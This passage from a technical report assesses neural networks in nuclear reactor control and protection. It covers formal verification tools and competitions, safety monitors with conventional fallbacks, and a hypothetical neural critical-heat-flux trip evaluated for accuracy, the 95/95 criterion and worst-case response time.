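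A crude calculation can hide this improvement by producing a range that grows while the true range shrinks. If a program records only that y lies between 0 and 1, it calculates a range of −0.5 to 2 after one step, −1 to 2 after two and −1.5 to 2 after three. Better tools reduce this effect by analysing the network and the plant together, but they usually still overestimate the range somewhat, and the error builds up with every step.

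Reachable sets also cover only a limited time. A Lyapunov function removes that limit. It is a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(next) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(now)

In the example, the excess power can serve as V. An excess of 1 or less halves at each step, and an excess of 2 falls to 1.5. The reduction is never less than 25%, so κ is 0.25. After ten steps the excess is at most 2 × 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.11, and it keeps shrinking while the controller runs. The program only has to check one step from every state between 0 and 2.

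Often a plant needs to show only that it stays within a limit, whether or not it reaches a particular target. A barrier function, h, is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The controller must never let h fall faster than a rate proportional to h itself:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If power must not exceed 105% of full power, h can be 105 − P, where P is the power in per cent. With α = 0.1 per second, P may rise by up to 0.5 percentage points a second at 100%, by up to 0.1 at 104%, and not at all at 105%, so the power can approach the limit but not cross it.

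These functions are easy to find for one quantity but hard to find for a whole reactor. Developers often train a second network to serve as V or h, and the verifier then has to check both networks together. Developers can make this check easier by including the verifier's bounds in the training. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated drone, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

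### What current tools can prove

Verification programs compete every year on a common set of problems, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which alpha-beta-CROWN won. There were 13 programs and 3,618 problems, with an average time limit of about two and a half minutes.

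The largest network in the competition recognises images and has 138 million learned numbers, but it appears in only 18 problems, some of which change a single pixel. Networks for control are far smaller. A set of problems about drone stability uses a network with 275 learned numbers, and a set about aircraft collision avoidance uses networks with about 13,000 each. The example network from the start of this report is within this range, with 3,651 learned numbers, but it has 20 inputs, and these control problems have no more than six.

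The best program on each set of problems in the competition gets 100 points for that set, however many it failed to solve, so the scores do not show what share of the problems remains unsolved. That share would still be a poor guide to reactor networks, because the people who proposed some of the sets had removed problems that simple methods could solve.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition gives ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. An AI coding tool wrote most of Vibecheck, the second-place program, over two months. The developer of another entrant acknowledges that it sometimes reports that a property holds without having proved it. Nuclear standards already set requirements for software tools, and an assessor could reasonably ask for a second verifier built on a different method.

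Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds its numbers, so an output proved to be just within the limit may exceed it in the plant. Developers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 1.19 instead of 1.2.

Proofs that include the controlled machine are harder still. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate exercise in which four programs worked on 12 such problems. One involves a car's cruise control, a network with five layers of 20 neurons. The programs have to prove that the car will not get too close to a braking car ahead for five seconds, given starting speeds that vary by less than 1%. Other problems last ten or 20 seconds. Reactor power can take minutes or hours to change, and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, affects the reactor for many hours afterwards.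 Step-by-step reachable sets would probably become too loose over such periods, so Lyapunov and barrier functions are more promising.

The language model that Lee and colleagues trained is more than twice the size of the competition's largest network, and it produces its answer one piece of text at a time. It may still not need a formal proof for the task they studied, because its only varying input is the target power. If the target can differ from the starting power by up to 50% either way, in steps of 0.1%, there are 1,001 possible inputs. Researchers could run all of them through the simulator with random choices in the model's output switched off. This would become impossible once the model received the many readings that a plant controller needs.

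### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about a controller and a plant applies to the equations that model the plant. In the competition's drone problem, the designers replaced the drone's equations with a network trained to imitate them. This made the problem easier to verify, but a proof then applies only to the network's approximation of those equations, which is a step further from the real drone.

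Engineers can allow for some error in the plant model. In the two-neuron example, the controller reduces an excess of 2 to 1.5 in one step. If effects missing from the model add at most 0.5 per step, the excess never rises above 2. The verifier can confirm this calculation, but engineers can establish that 0.5 is large enough only by taking measurements on the plant. If the missing effects add 0.6, the proof no longer applies, and the power can keep rising.

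The proof also assumes that x is the true excess. If the power sensor reads 0.4 points too low, the network receives zero when the true excess is 0.4, and the rods stop moving. A verifier can treat a sensor's error as another input with a known range, but this does not cover a frozen sensor, whose error has no fixed limit.

The written property may also omit some of the plant's safety requirements. If it requires only that the final power be within 5% of the target, as in the test by Lee and colleagues, a controller could satisfy it and still overheat the fuel before reaching that power. Some requirements cannot yet be written as a property of the network.

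| Requirement | Can developers write it as a property? |
|---|---|
| Rod speed stays within a limit | Yes, for the network alone |
| Higher power never leads to slower insertion of the rods | Yes, by comparing two copies of the network, which the competition's 2026 format allows |
| Reactor power never exceeds a limit | Yes, but only for a stated model of the plant |
| The answer arrives within 100 milliseconds | Not from the network's formula, because timing also depends on the hardware and code |
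| The network fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands | Only if someone can state how often each input occurs |
| The network recognises every pipe break | No, because nobody has a formula for which readings come from a pipe break |
| An operator can understand the output | No, because it depends on the operator |
| The network is safe in conditions that nobody foresaw | No, because the property has to state the conditions |

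Formal verification is therefore more useful for controlling power, where engineers can write down the limits, than for diagnosing accidents.

### A monitor that hands over to a conventional controller

Engineers can also add a simple monitor instead of proving that the network is safe. The monitor checks the state of the plant and transfers control to a conventional controller if the plant comes too close to a limit. Engineers then need to prove that the monitor and the conventional controller keep the plant safe whatever the network does.

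The difficult part is the moment of switching. The plant must still be in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and it continues to change while the monitor works and control passes over. For a limit on power, the monitor must switch at or below

limit − (fastest rise × time to switch) − further rise under the fallback

Suppose the limit is 105% of full power, and fixed limits on the rod drives prevent the network from raising power by more than 0.4 points a second. The monitor checks every 0.5 seconds, takes 0.2 seconds to calculate and another 0.3 seconds to transfer control, so the longest delay is one second. Power then rises by up to one more point before the fallback stops the increase. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at 105 − 0.4 − 1.0 = 103.6% or lower.

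This calculation has the same form as the one for a trip's set point and also needs worst-case values. It assumes the worst command the network could give, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. But they must show that the fallback works from every state in which it might take over. That state includes more than the reactor's power. For example, if the network has already fully inserted the rods, the fallback cannot use them to lower the power further. One type of barrier function can help by showing that, in each state, at least one permitted command will keep the plant safe.

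The transfer itself can disturb the plant. Many conventional controllers keep a running total of past errors, and if that total is out of date when the controller takes over, its first command may move the rods too far. The fallback therefore has to follow the plant's readings even while the network is in control. The monitor is also vulnerable to faults in sensors it shares with the network.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tried such an arrangement on a small simulated robot. They trained a network to steer the robot through an obstacle-free left turn, then added obstacles. Every 0.2 seconds, a program calculated where the network could take the robot over the next ten steps. If that area overlapped an obstacle, a conventional controller steered the robot around it, and the network took over again once the network's path was clear.

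Looking further ahead made the system more cautious. Increasing the number of steps from ten to 30 raised the fallback's time in control from 27% to 32% of the journey, and lengthened the journey from about 78 seconds to about 89. One reason was that the reachable sets became looser and sometimes overlapped an obstacle that the robot would have avoided. The calculation also became too slow. At 15 steps it took 0.26 seconds, longer than the interval between checks.

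Yang and colleagues counted a setting as fast enough if its average time was below 0.2 seconds, but a plant would have to judge by the longest time. They also assumed without proof that the fallback was safe, and they acknowledge that it could leave the robot in a state from which the network cannot recover. A reactor monitor could avoid the slow calculation by using a fixed switching point such as 103.6%. But the network could then never control the reactor between 103.6% and 105%, even when its commands would have been safe.

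### When each approach makes sense

Formal verification is most attractive for a small network with few inputs and a well-understood plant. It does not reduce performance during operation, because nothing interrupts the network. Retraining invalidates the proof, but a computer can attempt a new one automatically, which takes much less work than repeating a long series of tests. If the verifier returns "unknown", developers can try a smaller network or a narrower range of conditions. If they narrow the range, the plant can use the network only within it.

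A monitor suits networks that are too large to verify or that developers expect to change often. It needs a fallback that can keep the plant safe from any state in which the switch might occur, and enough safety margin to switch in time. Verification and monitoring also work well together. A proof that the network alone never outputs an excessive rod speed would reduce how often the monitor has to switch to the fallback, and the monitor would still protect the plant if the proof's assumptions about the reactor or its sensors were wrong.

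The monitor is easier to justify today for controlling reactor power, because plants already have conventional controllers that could serve as the fallback. But those controllers also make the network harder to justify, because it has to outperform them by enough to justify adding the monitor and the extra assessment. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, the language model outperformed the six-number rule mainly in large power decreases. A plant whose controller handles such decreases poorly could first try adding the second bank of rods to the rule, which an engineer can check by hand.

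## A fuel-overheating trip: one design held to all four requirements

If a controller lets reactor power rise too far, or the coolant pumps slow down, the reactor protection system has to shut down the reactor before the fuel overheats. No sensor directly measures how close the fuel is to overheating, so this trip is one of the more plausible uses for a neural network in a protection system. The trip also has to meet all four requirements at once, and there are published figures for its accuracy and response time.

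### When boiling stops cooling a fuel rod

Boiling normally cools a hot surface well, because steam bubbles carry heat away and fresh water takes their place. This stops working above the critical heat flux, a limit on the power passing through each unit of surface area. In a pressurised-water reactor, the bubbles merge into a blanket of steam that insulates the fuel rod. Engineers call this departure from nucleate boiling. In a boiling-water reactor, the film of water on the rod dries out. In both cases, the fuel keeps producing heat that the water no longer removes, so the rod's surface temperature jumps and the rod may fail.

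Engineers express the margin as the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR):

DNBR = predicted critical heat flux / actual heat flux

If boiling would fail at 3 megawatts per square metre and the rod gives off 1.5, the ratio is 2. At a ratio of 1, the rod has reached the limit. Experimenters find the critical heat flux by heating tubes or bundles of dummy rods until the temperature jumps. They then fit formulas called correlations to the results, or build a lookup table from them.

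Some plants already have computers that do this calculation and trip the reactor. *CPC Functional Design Requirements* lists seven American reactors with core protection calculators, at Arkansas Nuclear One, San Onofre (since closed), Waterford and Palo Verde. Training slides in NRC's *Core Protection Calculators* show the steps. The calculator reads neutron detectors outside the core, control-rod positions, coolant temperatures, pump speeds and pressure. It uses the detector readings to work out how power varies with height, and a table to find how the rod positions concentrate power in particular places. It estimates total power from both the neutrons and the rise in coolant temperature, and uses the higher value. It then calculates the DNBR, projects it ahead if the coolant flow is falling, and sends a trip signal if the result is below the set point.

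A trip based on a calculated quantity is therefore not new, but engineers wrote every step of this one. They also change it reluctantly. Champagne and Harris (2022), in *WF3 Core Protection Calculator Project*, report that Waterford 3 kept the same safety algorithms when it prepared to replace its calculators' old computers. The plant still needed a licence amendment, which the NRC approved in August 2021.

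A 1977 report in the NRC's files describes a simpler trip that Westinghouse reactors use to protect against the same boiling limit. The trip is based on the difference between the coolant's outlet and inlet temperatures, which is roughly proportional to core power.

### How learned models compare with tables and correlations

The largest public collection of critical heat flux measurements has 24,579 points from 59 sources, all from evenly heated vertical tubes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency built a benchmark on it. *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules, which include two reference methods. One is a 2006 lookup table, made from nearly the same data, that gives the critical heat flux for each combination of pressure, flow and steam content. The other is a neural network with eight hidden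 layers and 8,471 learned parameters.

Over the whole collection, the table's average error is 19.8% and its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 36.3%. (The document swaps the labels on these two figures.) The network's corresponding errors are 8.0% and 12.6%, and its root-mean-square error on data kept out of training is 13.4%.

More data probably helped, since *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019) used only 1,865 points and its learned models did no better than the table on tubes that were not in their training data.

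The benchmark also had a blind test of 560 points. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 submitted models, including 30 neural networks and 17 models based on decision trees. Within the range of the training data, the best models had errors one-third to one-half the size of the table's. In tubes wider than any in the training data, the best models still had about half the table's error, but models generally became much less accurate, and networks deteriorated more than trees.

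Models also disagreed widely in gaps inside the training range. For example, at one fixed pressure, flow and steam content, the table's prediction falls smoothly as the tube gets wider, from 1,258 kilowatts per square metre at 2 millimetres to 445 at 16. The reference network's prediction starts at 658, drops to 305 at 5 millimetres, rises to 450 at 8, falls to 377 at 11 and rises again to 484 at 15. There is no apparent physical reason for this zigzag, and it can't be detected from the network's 8% average error.

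A reactor core contains bundles of rods, not tubes, and water mixes between the channels in a bundle. In *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) applied networks trained on tube data to 4,863 rod-bundle experiments without retraining. Some of their models are hybrids, in which a network learns only to correct the output of a table or correlation.

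| Method | Median error in tubes | Median error in rod bundles | Bundle predictions wrong by more than 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 46% |
| Lookup table corrected by a network | 6.9% | 15.5% | 29% |
| Network alone | 7.6% | 20.2% | 39% |
| Bowring correlation | 32.5% | 36.9% | 65% |
| Bowring correlation corrected by a network | 7.7% | 28.7% | 57% |

The three learned models perform almost equally well in tubes, but in bundles the corrected Bowring correlation is worse than the plain lookup table. The tube test therefore did not show which model would transfer badly. About a third of the bundle conditions had an equivalent diameter beyond the training range, and for the models in the table, only about half of the conditions lay within the combinations of inputs that the tube data covered.

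The critical heat flux formula is only one source of error. In one example, changing the assumed mixing between channels altered the DNBR by more than 45%, which matters more than the choice between a table and a network.

The comparison also leaves out the method a plant would replace, which is a correlation fitted to tests of its particular fuel. According to the benchmark's rules, reactor design still requires these correlations because general methods are not accurate enough. Beating the lookup table is therefore a fairly easy test. The benchmark's second phase will move towards real fuel, starting with ring-shaped channels and unevenly heated tubes, with rod bundles later. Submissions for the first step are due in September 2027, according to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*.

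### The 95/95 criterion

American practice requires a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest rod does not reach its critical heat flux in normal operation or foreseeable disturbances. This "95/95" criterion determines how far above 1 the calculated DNBR must stay.

Let R be the predicted critical heat flux divided by the measured one. If R is 1.2, the prediction is 20% too high, and a rod with a calculated DNBR of 1.2 is already at the critical heat flux. Engineers therefore need a DNBR limit higher than R in at least 95% of cases.

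The simplest way to find such a limit is to make 59 random comparisons with experiments and take the largest R. If more than 5% of all comparisons had a higher R, the chance that 59 random ones would include none of them would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Equivalently, engineers can propose a limit and check that R stays below it in all 59 random comparisons.

With more data, and errors that follow a bell curve, they can use

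limit = mean of R + k × standard deviation of R

where k is about 1.68 for 5,000 comparisons. The reference network's test results have a mean of 1.013 and a standard deviation of 0.123, which gives a limit of 1.22. For the lookup table, the same calculation gives 1.63. These limits apply only to tubes.

The 95/95 criterion needs only 59 trials, whereas supporting a failure probability of one in 1,000 takes 4,603 failure-free tests at 99% confidence, or 2,995 at 95%. The criterion needs fewer because it allows a 5% chance of being wrong. It can allow this because it concerns how far a prediction may be too optimistic for one rod when the plant is right at its limit, not how often the trip system fails to act. A program that met the criterion could still freeze and then miss every accident.

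As in the Sizewell B tests, the trials must also be independent and represent real conditions. The rod-bundle database that Furlong and colleagues used contains 11,077 measurements but only 235 test sections. If a network handles one section's geometry wrongly, it will probably make the same error on every measurement from that section. Pooling different fuels can also hide weaknesses. The corrected lookup table was wrong by more than 25% in 22% of cases with four-by-four bundles and 36% of cases with five-by-five bundles.

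### A hypothetical design

The following design is hypothetical and untested. It keeps the existing core protection calculation except for the critical heat flux formula, which it replaces with a lookup table corrected by a small network. Some evidence supports using a hybrid. *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with only nine training points, in which a network alone had an error of 48%, while networks that corrected a correlation stayed below 6.4%.

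The network has four inputs: coolant channel diameter, pressure, flow and steam content. Its hidden layers are the same size as the benchmark network's, so it has about 8,400 learned parameters. Each of four protection channels runs an identical copy with fixed weights. Ten times a second, each copy does its calculation for 20 heights along the hottest part of the core. If a reading is invalid or outside the tested range, the protection channel votes to trip.

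The network may lower the table's value by any amount, since this can cause only an unneeded trip. It may raise the value by no more than 30%, because an unlimited increase could hide a real danger.

Since the reactor trips when the DNBR falls too low, the allowances now go above the limit:

set point = 95/95 limit + sensor errors + (rate of fall × response time)

Assume that R has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which makes the limit 1.25. Allow 0.05 for sensor errors. Also assume that in the worst accident the ratio falls by 0.1 a second, and that three seconds pass before the rods take effect. The set point is then 1.25 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 1.60. If the ratio is normally 2.0, that leaves 0.40 for routine disturbances.

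The standard deviation of 0.15 is the weakest assumption. Calculated from the published scores, the corrected lookup table's root-mean-square error in rod bundles was about 38%. Using that as the standard deviation gives a rough limit of 1.64 and a set point of 1.99, so the reactor could hardly run. The design depends on retraining with rod-bundle data to cut this error by more than half, which nobody has shown it would do.

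The cap on the network's correction gives some protection against faults. If the table's DNBR is below 1.23, even the maximum 30% increase leaves the result below 1.60, so the channel votes to trip whatever the network outputs. If the table's DNBR is between 1.23 and 1.60, a corrupted network could still prevent a trip.

### Dividing up three-quarters of a second

In two published tables of response-time limits, the low-DNBR trip has less time to respond to most of its inputs than the high-pressure trip, which needs only one comparison. In one plant's table, held by the NRC, the low-DNBR trip has 0.75 seconds for most inputs and 1.35 seconds for control-rod positions, while the high-pressure trip has 1.15 seconds. In a second NRC table, the low-DNBR trip has 0.68 seconds for most inputs and the high-pressure trip has 0.90 seconds.

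For the hypothetical design, we assume that 0.75 seconds covers everything from the sensor to the release of the rods. The total is a published value, but its division among the steps is assumed.

| Step | Time allowed (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Sensor responds and electronics convert the signal | 250 |
| Reading waits for the next calculation to start | 100 |
| Calculation | 100 |
| Channels exchange votes | 100 |
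| Breakers open and rods are free to fall | 150 |
| Reserve | 50 |
| **Total** | **750** |

The rods then need another 2.25 seconds to take effect, which brings the total to the three seconds used in the set-point calculation. The conventional steps take up to 60 of the 100 milliseconds for calculation, and the network may use 20.

Making the network faster than that gains very little. Saving ten milliseconds would lower the set point by 0.001, whereas reducing the standard deviation of R from 0.15 to 0.14 would lower it by 0.017. A guarantee that the network never exceeds its allotted time matters more than extra speed.

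### How to guarantee the time

That guarantee concerns the worst-case execution time, and timing many runs of the program cannot provide it. *Deep Neural Network Approach to Estimate Early Worst-Case Execution Time* (2021) points out that testers cannot assume they have found the worst input or the worst starting state of the processor. The paper also describes a network trained to estimate the worst case early in development. This estimate may help a designer choose hardware, but it does not provide the guarantee either.

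Much of the variation comes from caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. The hypothetical network does about 163,000 multiplications per calculation. Suppose the processor runs at 100 million cycles a second, and each multiplication takes one cycle if its weight is in the cache and 100 cycles if the weight has to come from main memory. The calculation then takes 1.6 milliseconds when all the weights are in the cache and 163 milliseconds when none are. It might take two milliseconds in every test, then much longer when another program fills the cache.

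A simpler processor might keep all the weights in its own memory and take at most ten cycles for each multiplication. It would always finish within 16.3 milliseconds, which is slower than the first processor at its fastest but within the 20 milliseconds allowed. An engineer can check this bound by counting operations, because the network performs the same operations for every input.

Graphics processors (GPUs) are much faster on average, but their timing is hard to bound. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (2024) explains that manufacturers optimise them for average speed, with features that make their timing harder to analyse. It proposes a processor that reads and writes external memory on a fixed schedule, set before the program runs.

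Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. A network on an FPGA can take the same number of clock cycles every time. With 100 multipliers in parallel, the hypothetical network would take about 16 microseconds, plus some overhead. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) calls an FPGA design a "white box", which is an advantage for certification because an assessor can examine the circuit.

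*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) gives this kind of guarantee for a model racing car. The guaranteed time is 82.83 milliseconds, and the car's controller has to respond every 100 milliseconds. Engineers can use a guaranteed time, but not an average, in a response-time budget.

### Changing one choice at a time

The table shows what happens when only one feature of the hypothetical design changes. M marks an effect that researchers have measured, though never in a reactor trip. C marks an effect calculated from the example's numbers or from how the design works, and A marks an assumption.

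| Change | Accuracy | Fault tolerance | Interpretability | Response time | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network ten times larger** | Better within the training range (M) | More weights to corrupt (C) | No better (A) | 163 ms on the same processor, too slow (C) | Slightly fewer (A) |
| **Five networks instead of one** | Slightly better (A) | Median output ignores two bad networks (C) | Disagreement gives a warning but no reason (C) | 82 ms, too slow (C) | More, if disagreement causes a trip (A) |
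| **One small decision tree** | Worse (A) | Fewer numbers to protect (C) | A person can read every branch (C) | Much shorter (C) | More (A) |
| **Rounded weights** | Slightly worse (A) | A flipped bit does limited damage (C) | Unchanged (C) | Easier to guarantee (M) | About the same (A) |
| **Set point of 1.70** | Tolerates larger errors (C) | Covers small faults only (A) | Unchanged (C) | Unchanged (C) | More (A) |
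| **Second, different calculation** | Network unchanged (C) | Much better against network errors (A) | The second calculation is easy to check (A) | Unchanged if run in parallel (A) | More, since either can trip (C) |

In the benchmark, larger models were generally more accurate within the training range. Suppose a network ten times larger reduces the standard deviation of R from 0.15 to 0.13, which lowers the set point by 0.034. On the simple processor, the whole calculation would take 223 milliseconds, and a new reading might have to wait just as long for the next calculation to start. The extra delay would raise the set point by 0.025, cancelling most of the gain, and the total response time would exceed the published 0.75 seconds. An FPGA would solve the timing problem, but the assessor would have to review a more complicated circuit.

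Running five networks would also miss the deadline on one simple processor. Five processors could run them in parallel if they do not slow one another down by sharing memory. In the dryout study by Furlong and colleagues, an ensemble that corrected an older correlation had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 6.9% for the correlation alone. Much of that improvement may come from the correction rather than averaging several networks. The study also used conditions at the tube's inlet, which are much less informative in a rod bundle because water mixes between channels.

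Disagreement among the five networks could warn of unfamiliar conditions, but if the warning can trip the reactor, false warnings must be very rare. The design makes 864,000 calculations a day, so a false warning once in a million calculations would come about every 28 hours. Since all four channels run the same networks on nearly the same readings, they would probably vote to trip together. Requiring the disagreement to last for several calculations would help but add some delay.

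A small decision tree is the easiest to review, but its output jumps wherever the tree splits. If it split at the reactor's normal pressure, ordinary sensor noise could switch it between two answers. If those answers were 10% apart, the calculated DNBR could drop from 1.65 to 1.50 and cause a trip even though nothing had changed in the core. Using the tree only to correct the smooth lookup table would make the jumps smaller. The benchmark results do not show whether this would be accurate enough, because most of the tree-based models that did well combine many trees and are no longer easy to read.

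Rounding the weights to fixed-point numbers is the most attractive change. These numbers have a set number of digits after the point, so the processor can treat them like whole numbers. The model car's 82.83 milliseconds depended on them, because with floating-point numbers the analysis became too inaccurate to guarantee the deadline. Fixed-point numbers also limit the damage from a flipped bit. In a 16-bit format that covers −8 to 8, one flipped bit changes a weight by at most 8, whereas in a floating-point number it can turn 0.5 into 10³⁸. Rounding to the 16-bit format changes each weight by no more than about 0.0001, but developers still have to test the rounded network because that version would run in the plant.

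Raising the set point to 1.70 requires no change to the network, and it would meet the 95/95 criterion even if the standard deviation of R were 0.21 instead of 0.15. But a disturbance that lowers the ratio to 1.65 would then trip the reactor. To keep the original gap of 0.40 between the operating ratio and the set point, the plant would have to run at a ratio of 2.10, which could reduce power by up to 5%. The wider margin also would not help if the network were badly wrong.

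For that, the plant needs a second calculation of a different kind. The Westinghouse temperature-difference trip is a good candidate because it doesn't need to predict critical heat flux while the plant is running. It should have its own hardware and, where possible, its own sensors. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) instead correct aircraft collision avoidance networks with a table that stores the right answer for every listed input that a network gets wrong. They can do this because a complete table of correct outputs already exists for their task, but none exists for critical heat flux in a rod bundle.

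The second calculation's set point involves the same choice as the conventional backup trip described earlier. If the set point is strict enough to protect the fuel without the network, the second calculation may often trip the reactor first, and the plant gains nothing from the network's accuracy. If the set point is looser, the safety case has to show how often the network fails.

A sensible version of the design would therefore combine the small network with rounded weights, a simple processor or FPGA, and a separate temperature-difference trip. Whether it is worth building depends on the assumed standard deviation of 0.15, which developers could check by retraining the network on some of the rod-bundle test sections and calculating the 95/95 limit from sections kept out of training. They should compare the result with the correlation for the plant's own fuel. Such correlations often have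 limits of around 1.2, so the hypothetical network's limit of 1.25 would be no improvement.
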